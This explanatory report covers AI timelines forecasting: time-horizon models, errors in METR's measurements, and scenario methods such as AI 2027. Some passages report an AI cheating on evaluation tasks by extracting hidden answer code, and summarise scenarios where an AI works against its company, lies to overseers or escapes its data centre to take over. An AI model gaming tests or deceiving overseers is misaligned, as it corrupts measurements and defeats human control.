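The AI Futures Model, which replaced this one in December 2025, expresses the choice between growth shapes as a single parameter, the difficulty growth factor *d*. Each doubling of the time horizon takes *d* times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. A value of 1 means doublings stay equally hard. The old superexponential curve corresponds to 0.9, and Lifland's median in the new model is 0.92. For any value below 1, the horizon becomes infinite at a finite amount of effective compute, so the date depends on how quickly companies can reach that amount.

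Published estimates of this parameter's effect differ widely. In Kokotajlo's experiment, described earlier, switching to a constant doubling time moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Kwa reports in his note for METR that changing the factor could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The late dates in both comparisons assume a factor of 1, so the 15 years between them must come from other inputs. Kokotajlo used his own settings, while Kwa was probably using the model's defaults. Kwa gives the default median for the required horizon as 125 years, and that requirement matters much more when each doubling takes as long as the last. With the earlier figures of 15 minutes and 4.5 months, raising the requirement from one working year to 125 adds 31 months if the doubling time is constant, but only six months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

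The expected slowdown in compute growth widens the gap further. A doubling that takes a few months today could take much longer in the 2030s, so settings that leave many doublings until then delay the date far more than they would at today's pace.

Kwa suspected that nobody could pin the factor down, because time horizons are too poorly defined.

### Where the five-year shift came from

With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicts the same milestone in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the difference down as follows.

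| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | about 1 year |
| Compute and the human workforce grow more slowly | about 1 year |
| New values for other parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year |

About three of the five years come from changes to the equations. The two years in the first row come from the two corrections described earlier, to how hard software improvements are to find and to how much AI speeds up research before the milestone. Half of the second correction fixes the bug, and the other half revises a formula that the modellers had chosen deliberately but later considered too optimistic.

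New evidence about AI had a smaller effect. Progress in 80% time horizons had been slower than the old settings predicted, which accounts for 0.6 years of the last row. The individual figures are approximate and may depend on the order in which the modellers made the changes, because the changes interact. For example, less help from AI causes a longer delay when compute is also growing slowly.

Part of the shift also depends on the starting point. With a constant doubling time, the old model's date is September 2028, which leaves a difference of just over three years. The simple formulas above gave waits that differed by 36 months, but the two versions of the old model are only 20 months apart because the speed-up from AI takes more months off the longer wait than the shorter one. The speed-up also means that the version the modellers labelled "exponential" wasn't exponential in calendar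 time, as titotal noticed.

### A model without time horizons

Kwa's simplified model is a more thorough test of structure than a correction to an existing model, because it omits time horizons, superexponential growth and a separate treatment of research taste. It still predicts enormous change by the mid-2030s. In most simulations, algorithmic efficiency rises at least a thousandfold by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Kwa's median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research is close to Lifland's adjusted median for the Automated Coder, although these are different milestones.

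Kwa's model neither supports nor undermines the forecasts of a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Model can reach superintelligence by mid-2031 in its faster runs because AI eventually becomes better than people at choosing experiments. Kwa's model has no equation for this and can't be used to estimate the time from automated research to superintelligence.

The very late dates also mostly disappear, but largely because Kwa's range for the automation velocity excludes them, so their absence doesn't show that they were wrong. In a discussion of the model, Kwa said his overall view was more uncertain than its output.

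His model also uses a disputable logistic curve for automation. He chose it because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that, once AI can do more than half of the work, each further gain in capability automates the same fraction of the remaining work.

The last tasks could be harder to automate than the logistic curve implies. In the earlier rough calculation for Kwa's model, AI took 5.7 years to reach 99% automation, including 2.7 years to get from 90% to 99%. If that last step needed twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the curve implies, AI would reach 99% automation 2.7 years later. Kwa's ranges don't include this possibility, because he varied the curve's steepness but not its shape.

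## Errors in the measurements that feed the models

A model with sensible equations can still give the wrong date if its starting data are wrong. Several of the models above start from METR's time horizons. METR publishes its analysis code and results, so outsiders can see how much its choices affect the results. An error in the current horizon length usually moves a forecast by months, while an error in the growth rate can move it by years.

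### How METR estimates a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. For most of them, METR hired professionals, timed their work and took the geometric mean of their successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the particular project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and an established team member would probably be quicker. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates instead.

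Each AI attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task:

*p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))*

Here *p* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *σ* is the same logistic function that Kwa uses. The 50% time horizon is *h*, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the AI's actual results most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon at any other success rate *q* is

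*h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)*

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, imply an *h* of about 12 hours and a *β* of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or 71 minutes. The same curve gives it a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and success rates on individual tasks can differ widely. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

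### Other ways to analyse the same results

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had penalised large values of *β* (regularisation) and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. METR then checked how much its other choices mattered, concentrating on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the limits of the suite.

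Occasional failures on the easiest tasks can inflate the estimated 50% horizon. The logistic curve gives almost no chance of failure at tasks of a few seconds, so it can fit these failures only by flattening overall. Because the suite has so few long tasks to constrain the fit, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

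METR tried eleven other curves and fitting methods, and the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. To compare their accuracy, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve, predicted the AI's success on the missing family and measured the error. The most accurate version gave every AI the same slope and put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

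METR also estimated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. For most AIs this changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of research engineering tasks. On one of them Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, rather than that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers in training. Simple checks turned up no sign of memorisation, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

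METR is least sure about how long the tasks take humans. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be those METR has overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs. METR can't remove this noise, so it added more, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% with the standard curve. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

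Most of these changes shorten the horizon, but accounting for failed human attempts lengthens it. METR averages only successful attempts, although a person giving up after ten hours is also evidence that a task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

### From an error in the horizon to an error in the date

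With a constant doubling time, correcting the present horizon changes the date by

*delay = doubling time × log₂(old horizon ÷ corrected horizon)*

Halving the horizon delays the milestone by one doubling time, however far away the milestone is. The table applies this to METR's results for Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of four months.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | none |
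| Same slope for every AI | about 8 h 20 min | 2.1 months |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

These delays are small beside the disagreements about required horizons, and smaller still if growth is superexponential.

METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice in the analysis. It tries to capture this in its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and refitting the curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The lower end would delay a forecast by five months, and the upper end would bring it forward by almost ten.

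Even that interval covers only tasks like those already in the suite. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and each factor of ten shifts the forecast by about 13 months if horizons double every four months. The formula uses only the ratio of the required horizon to the present one, so an error that inflates both equally cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the forecaster takes the present horizon from METR's tidy test tasks but estimates the required one by thinking about real projects at an AI company.

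### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the doubling time applies to every remaining doubling, so the error in the forecast date is larger for more distant milestones. The doubling time that METR (2026) estimated in January depended heavily on which years the fit included. The waits below are the times needed to go from a 12-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, which takes 7.38 doublings.

| AIs included in the fit | Doubling time | Wait |
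|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 4.0 years |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years |

The first and last rows differ by more than two years, which is far longer than any of the delays from reanalysing Opus 4.6. This difference would double if the milestone were twice as many doublings away.

A forecaster who thinks progress sped up in 2024 has a good reason to use the shortest window, since the older data describe a slower period. But fewer AIs remain in that window, so each one has more influence on the estimated trend. METR estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. Those two estimates give a doubling time of 3.7 months. Replacing the Opus 4.5 estimate with the low or high end of METR's interval, 170 or 729 minutes, while keeping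 the Sonnet estimate fixed changes the doubling time to 6 or 2.5 months, respectively.

That calculation exaggerates the problem, because both AIs took the same tests, and an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found this pattern when he carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation he tried changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% change would shift a wait of 2.6 years by about three months. An AI wrote nearly all of his code, so the result deserves an independent check.

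He also identified a bias that he couldn't test without more data from METR. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, those people would have finished sooner than typical professionals, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent AIs relative to those of older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

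Changing the tasks can also change the measured growth rate. In January METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested some of the AIs. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With the early points lower and the later ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no AI had become more capable. The shorter doubling time cuts the wait in the example by more than eight months. METR attributes the change to the new tasks, which probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

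### When an AI outgrows the tests

METR needs tasks that an AI usually fails in order to estimate the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. For more capable AIs, the 50% point lies beyond nearly all of the data, so its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The long tasks also have the least reliable lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Since May 2026, its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

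METR (2026) ran into a further difficulty in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public AI it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

- counting the cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40;
- discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data at all;
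- counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

At a four-month doubling time, an AI with the lowest of these horizons would take 30 months to reach a 2,000-hour horizon, and one with the highest would take less than a year. The choice of scoring rule alone therefore shifts the forecast by at least 18 months. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not far ahead of other leading AIs. That is a reasonable way to assess one AI's risks, but a forecaster can't use the assessment as independent evidence that the trend has continued, because it partly relied on that trend.

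METR has since added other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments. Its newest time horizons come from a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about one working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from a 40-hour week to 2,000 hours (5.6 doublings) in just over 20 months.

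The new suite includes much longer tasks, which raise the limit on what it can measure, but their lengths are estimates. If those estimates were all four times too high, correcting them would move the forecast date back by about seven months. The update also includes work that requires judgement, on which AI did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff scored new evaluations designed by AI models and found none of them useful.

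### Test tasks and real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He relies partly on internal OpenAI figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of real research tasks that its agents completed on their own.

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
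|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these into rough time horizons if we assume that all tasks in a row have the same length, near the middle of the range. The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. A working week is 18 times as long as the October horizon, a gap of about 4.2 doublings, or 15 months at METR's latest rate. Part of that gap probably arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects and so do the same work faster than METR's contractors would.

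Adding 15 months to a forecast would correct for the gap between the two horizons only if their ratio stayed at 18. Between March and October, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled only about every five months. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16, because success rose more on the longer tasks than a curve of fixed slope would imply. Naam also finds slow growth at the 80% level between June and October. The 80% figures here are weak evidence because they extend a curve drawn through only two points to tasks much shorter than any in the data. If they are roughly right, forecasts for work that requires high reliability have the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong starting point, so a fixed delay won't correct them.

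## Writing a single detailed scenario

The models in the previous sections calculate a date from quantities such as compute and time horizons. They leave out events such as a government seizing a company's chips or a rival country stealing its software, either of which could change when the milestone arrives. To think through such events, some forecasters write a scenario forecast, a detailed, dated story of one future that is as likely as the author can make it. Writing in detail forces the author to settle questions that a model leaves open, but it also makes the whole story very unlikely to come true.

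### One year at a time

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) shows the method in its simplest form. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 assuming that all of it had happened, and continued in the same way to 2026. Each year's forecast is therefore conditional on the years before it. The story could be improbable, as long as he knew of no equally detailed story that he found clearly more plausible.

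He worked forwards because most storytellers choose an ending and then arrange events to reach it. In the essay, each year's difficulties lead to the next year's developments. By 2023 the largest AI models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so in 2024 companies mostly refine the models they have. In 2025 they get better results by letting models run for longer before answering, and AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The same technique produces useful AI assistants in 2026.

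He based some of his numbers on Cotra's model, but assumed that hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency would improve about 50% faster than she projected. In his story, each had improved tenfold by 2025, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 cost ten million.

Other parts came from asking how people would react. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo recalls working out what would happen once millions of people were talking to chatbots. Users would ask the chatbots about their feelings, companies would train them to give dull official answers, and users would then demand more personality. He says he wouldn't have thought about this without going year by year.

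He also admitted that he made up much of the story. He kept several events that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of better ones, and he expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. His specific claims made the essay easy to correct. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans would get their news from social media. He had also been missing information about the present, since he learned the day after publishing that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users.

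*Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten article, credits the essay with getting most things right but lists several errors. For example, AI first beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in the essay. A scenario can get the timing of one step wrong and still be roughly right about later ones.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo estimates that the 2021 essay took him about two months at half-time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. Its procedure has six steps:

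1. Describe the present, including what AI can do, who is ahead and how much compute each company has.
2. Write the next period as if everything before it had happened.
3. Ask what each company and government would do, given what it knows and wants.
4. Check the quantities against models and trends.
5. Revise the draft, or discard it and start again.
6. Write a second branch where the outcome depends on a decision.

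The team first wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. The blogger Scott Alexander later rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of AIs to speed up its own research. The authors measure the speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that the company makes in one week with AI's help.

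| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. In the story, algorithms and compute had each contributed about half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing at its normal rate. With a multiplier of 10, overall progress is therefore (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or 5.5 times as fast as before. The figure given in the story is about five.

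The same multiplier helps set the dates. For each milestone after the superhuman coder, "AI 2027" estimates how long people would take to reach it alone, then shortens that time to account for AI's help. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the scenario allows about five months. On this basis, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI that surpasses the best human researchers in August, and superintelligence in December.

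The numbers also have to be consistent from one month to the next. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent has 10%. One ending requires OpenBrain to have a much larger lead, so the President forces five other American companies to sell it most of their chips, which raises its share to 50%, five times DeepCent's. An author writing a less detailed scenario could say only that America had consolidated its lead, without working out where the chips came from.

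The team had no comparable model of politics. Kokotajlo told Sun that they asked congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks what they expected, and went with the best guess. In an early draft, California's AI safety bill SB 1047 became law. When that didn't happen, the team changed the story so that governments pass no meaningful regulation. In the published version, the Vice President also wins the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo has no confidence in that result.

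Readers of a story can't easily distinguish guesses of this kind from forecasts with more support, since both appear as plain statements of what happens. The authors try to help with notes in the text. In one, they explain that their forecasts up to the end of 2026 rely heavily on extrapolated trends, whereas progress in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than described. In another, placed in October 2027, they compare predicting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

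More than 100people, including experts in AI research and policy, commented on the draft in the largest round of review, in December 2024, although titotal notes that some reviewers saw only parts of the text. Such comments can help remove implausible steps, but they don't mean that the reviewers accepted the dates.

### Playing out the hard parts

When the team reached the most dramatic events of 2027, they stopped writing and ran tabletop exercises, games in which each person plays a company, a government or another actor. A game takes four hours and 8 to 14 players, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, when OpenBrain has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy of the company's AI. The team chose that moment because it is the last one that feels to them anything like a robust prediction.

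Players who pursue their own role's interests make it harder for an author to leave a government idle to suit the plot. They also think of moves the author has missed. In one game, players had their AIs build reliable lie detectors. The American and Chinese leaders could then check each other's compliance, which made a treaty possible. The President also used the detectors to test his staff's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors before that game.

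The team considered turning one of the games into the scenario but decided to write their own story and borrow ideas from the games. In *AI 2027*, lie detection is one of four ways to enforce a treaty, and politicians resist it because they don't want to be caught lying.

The games all start from the same point but have ended in very different ways. Most reach superintelligence, but the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a world war. This range suggests that events after April 2027 depend heavily on choices that trends don't determine. The share of games with a given ending is a poor estimate of its probability because the organisers wrote the rules and the starting position.

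### Two endings from one decision

In the story, a whistleblower comes forward in October 2027 with evidence that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. DeepCent is only two months behind, so stopping could give China the lead. In one branch OpenBrain races ahead, and in the other the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* summarises the outcomes as an AI takeover and "utopia (sort of)", respectively.

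The authors wrote the two endings in different ways, so the branches are not a true one-at-a-time analysis of the committee's vote, although they look like one. For the race ending, they continued forwards with whatever seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they first decided that humans would stay in control and then looked for the most likely way to get there, which is much closer to the backwards method that Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021.

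The good ending, the slowdown, requires more than the vote. OpenBrain's researchers also have to catch Agent-4 lying, build a weaker AI whose reasoning they can read, and develop a training method that gives its successor the right goals, all by January 2028. A reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, considers only the race ending realistic. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". The AI Futures Project accepts that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and it doesn't recommend either ending as a plan.

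### From a story to conditional forecasts

A reader may disagree with a scenario without knowing which part they disagree with. Lifland's *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an exercise that helps identify that part. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. They then read one another's scenarios in groups of three and estimated what their own median date for superintelligence would be if a scenario came true up to a given stage. They also answered similar questions about the chances of a good future and of humanity losing control.

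Their answers are conditional forecasts. With invented figures, two readers of the same scenario might respond as follows.

| What the reader has seen happen | Reader A's median | Reader B's median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2034 | 2050 |
| AI writes nearly all code at AI companies in 2027 | 2033 | 2047 |
| AI also runs most AI research in 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |

The readers' initial forecasts are 16 years apart but would nearly match after the second event. They agree about what follows automated research but disagree about whether it will happen as early as in the scenario. Evidence about automating research could therefore bring their forecasts closer, while more argument about takeoff speed would do little.

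Conditional forecasts can also expose an inconsistency. If *T* is superintelligence by 2035 and *S* is the first part of the scenario coming true, then

*P(T) = P(S) × P(T | S) + P(not S) × P(T | not S)*

Suppose a reader gives *T* a 30% chance overall, gives *S* a 25% chance, and would raise the chance of *T* to 60% after seeing *S*. The chance of both happening is 25% × 60%, or 15%. The chance of *T* happening without *S* must then be the other 15%, so if *S* doesn't happen, the chance of *T* is 15 ÷ 75, or 20%. A reader who wouldn't lower the forecast from 30% to 20% after *S* failed to happen has to change one of the other figures. The check uses probabilities because medians don't combine this way.

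One difficulty is that the reader has to imagine seeing every detail of a stage, including some that have no bearing on the date, and two readers may respond to different details. When Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and a fellow organiser ran a modified version for a student group, they dropped the conditional questions and thought the exercise was better without them. They added forecasts of seven AI benchmarks instead, but afterwards thought that was about four too many for the time available.

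Nearly all of the 23 people who gave feedback on the original workshop thought it was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more useful than the discussion. Kokotajlo has run shorter sessions, with three hours for writing. Afterwards the organisers arranged the scenarios along a wall from fastest to slowest, so people could see where their expectations diverged.

### Writing out a policy

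Authors can use the same method to test a plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone recommending an AI policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. If they can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

For example, a government might plan to retrain workers displaced by AI, because workers displaced by past waves of automation moved into new kinds of job. To write the scenario, the author has to name the new jobs. If AI can do all office work, people might move into manual work, but then the author has to consider how soon automated researchers will build capable robots. Similarly, if the goal is to beat China to AGI, the scenario has to continue past the victory and describe what America does with its lead while China tries to catch up.

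The AI Futures Project found a gap in its plans by writing a scenario in which America and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. The team realised that neither country could trust such an agreement without technology to verify it, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the scenario to develop that technology, and this changed which policies they considered urgent in the real world.

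Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because an author can make a bad policy pass by assuming that everyone cooperates. To guard against this, the AI Futures Project suggests asking at each point whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests. One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The project's guidance allows for irrational behavior if the author explains why it occurs.

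The story with the verification programme became *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it recommends a deal between the major powers in which America and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that the aim is to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

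The 2040 in the title is when superintelligence arrives if governments follow the plan. Without their intervention, it would arrive in 2030 in the story. The 2040 date is not a timelines forecast, because it depends on policies that the authors recommend but don't predict.

Readers have scrutinised *AI 2040* in the same way. A comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the plan depends on political leaders accepting, by 2028, the AI safety community's view of the race with China. The commenter also finds it odd that the American government never takes over the AI companies, since that might be popular with voters. If that is right, the scenario leaves out the effect of a strong incentive. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand than the one in the story.

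### How quickly the probability falls

Every event that an author adds to a story makes the whole story less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. The probability of a sequence of events is

*P(all of them) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first two) × …*

If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of steps and the chance of each.

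| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Critics can overstate the problem by multiplying the wrong probabilities. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of automating coding by 2028 and a 40% chance of automating research by 2029, but the chance of automating research rises to 75% if coding is automated first. Multiplying 50% by 40% gives 20%, but the chance of both is 50% times 75%, or 37.5%. Steps with a common cause tend to happen together, so a scenario that includes them is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities suggests.

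Even if the full story is improbable, its ending could be likely, because other events could lead to it. For example, OpenBrain could build superintelligence without a whistleblower or a Chinese theft. To find the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, a forecaster would have to add up the probabilities of every path to it, including the many that nobody has written down.

A date taken from the story can still be misleading, even if the author chose the most likely event at every step. Suppose each of the ten steps above has an 80% chance of going to plan and otherwise takes a year longer. The story with no delays is the most likely single story, with an 11% chance. Any particular story with one delay has a 2.7% chance, and those with more delays are each less likely still. Yet the milestone arrives late in 89% of cases, and the median arrival date is two years later than the date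 in the most likely story. This bias would shrink if surprises sped things up as often as they slowed them down.

### Why a detailed story persuades

Adding details to a story lowers its probability but often makes it feel more likely. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the suspension could also have happened without an invasion. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

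Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' political predictions, reports a related effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts judged the chances of several possible futures for a country and then worked through detailed scenarios leading to them. Afterwards, they saw so many of the futures as likely that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas, although they were usually the better forecasters.

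The AI Futures Project acknowledges that authors are vulnerable too, because they find a future they have described in detail easier to imagine than one they haven't. It responds by writing several scenarios with different starting assumptions. Tetlock's results suggest this isn't enough unless the author also makes the scenarios' probabilities add up to 100%.

titotal suspects that so many people took *AI 2027* seriously because it combined a vivid story with technical appendices. The appendices support the dates to some extent, but the story adds little evidence for them because it takes the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027 as a starting point for later events.

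### What the authors claimed for it

When Sun raised the problem of multiplying probabilities, Kokotajlo agreed that the exact scenario was extremely unlikely to come true. He defended writing it by saying that people learn from the attempt and that he expected the story to broadly resemble what actually happens. The lie detectors support the first reason, because once someone has thought of them, analysts can study their effect on treaties whether or not the rest of the game was plausible. The second reason is a prediction, so it depends on how accurate the scenario turns out to be.

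Kokotajlo also hoped that other people would write their own branches, so that readers would see *AI 2027* as one path among many. The project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A contest brought in about 15 entries, most of which he considered poor. In one, life carried on normally until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre. He particularly wanted scenarios from optimists at AI companies, detailed enough to explain how they would make AI safe and who would control it.

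Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project clarified in a note added to the scenario that the authors didn't know when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their single most likely year at the time of publication, with medians somewhat later. For the speed of progress within 2027, they had used roughly their median guess. The story therefore combines an early start with a takeoff of roughly median speed, so its dates from March 2027 onwards are earlier than the authors' medians.

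## Planning with several contrasting scenarios

Someone who prepares only for the future in *AI 2027* may have the wrong plan if transformative AI arrives in 2040, or if it arrives on the scenario's schedule but under an international treaty. Scenario planning tests a plan against several contrasting futures, usually without giving them probabilities. Planners look for plans that would do reasonably well in most of the scenarios, rather than trying to predict which one will happen.

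### Shell's oil scenarios

The oil company Shell made the method famous. Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) is an insider's account of how it began. From 1965 Shell planned six years ahead on the assumption that its market would keep growing in a familiar way. Company studies then concluded that oil would soon become scarce, which cast doubt on every forecast in its planning system. Wack, who worked for Shell's French subsidiary, tried building four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The scenarios were little help because they led only to obvious, conflicting strategies.

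A later set of scenarios for the whole company covered a wide range of futures, but senior managers still couldn't act on it. They were used to uncertainty, since they regularly risked millions of dollars on exploratory drilling. But they could use geology to judge where to drill, and the scenarios offered no similar basis for judgment.

Wack's solution was to separate the real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences haven't yet unfolded. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream know that high water will reach them within days. Shell's planners calculated that in every scenario Iran's oil reserves would begin to shrink in the late 1970s, and concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and try to raise prices instead.

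The introduction to Wack's article credits Shell's scenarios with preparing the company for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Planners hope to prepare for AI in the same way. But one famous success, described by the man who ran the project, is weak evidence of how often the method works. Counting correct predictions wouldn't show this either, because Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction, as the Harvard Business Review (2013) notes.

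### Building a set

Most scenario sets for AI follow roughly the same steps:

1. List the uncertainties that could change the decision.
2. Give each one a few possible values and combine them in every way.
3. Discard combinations that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.
4. Group the rest and write up a few that differ widely.

Scenario planning differs from one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis mainly in that planners change several variables at once. They do this because a single variable never moves alone in the real world, according to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of research on Wack's papers.

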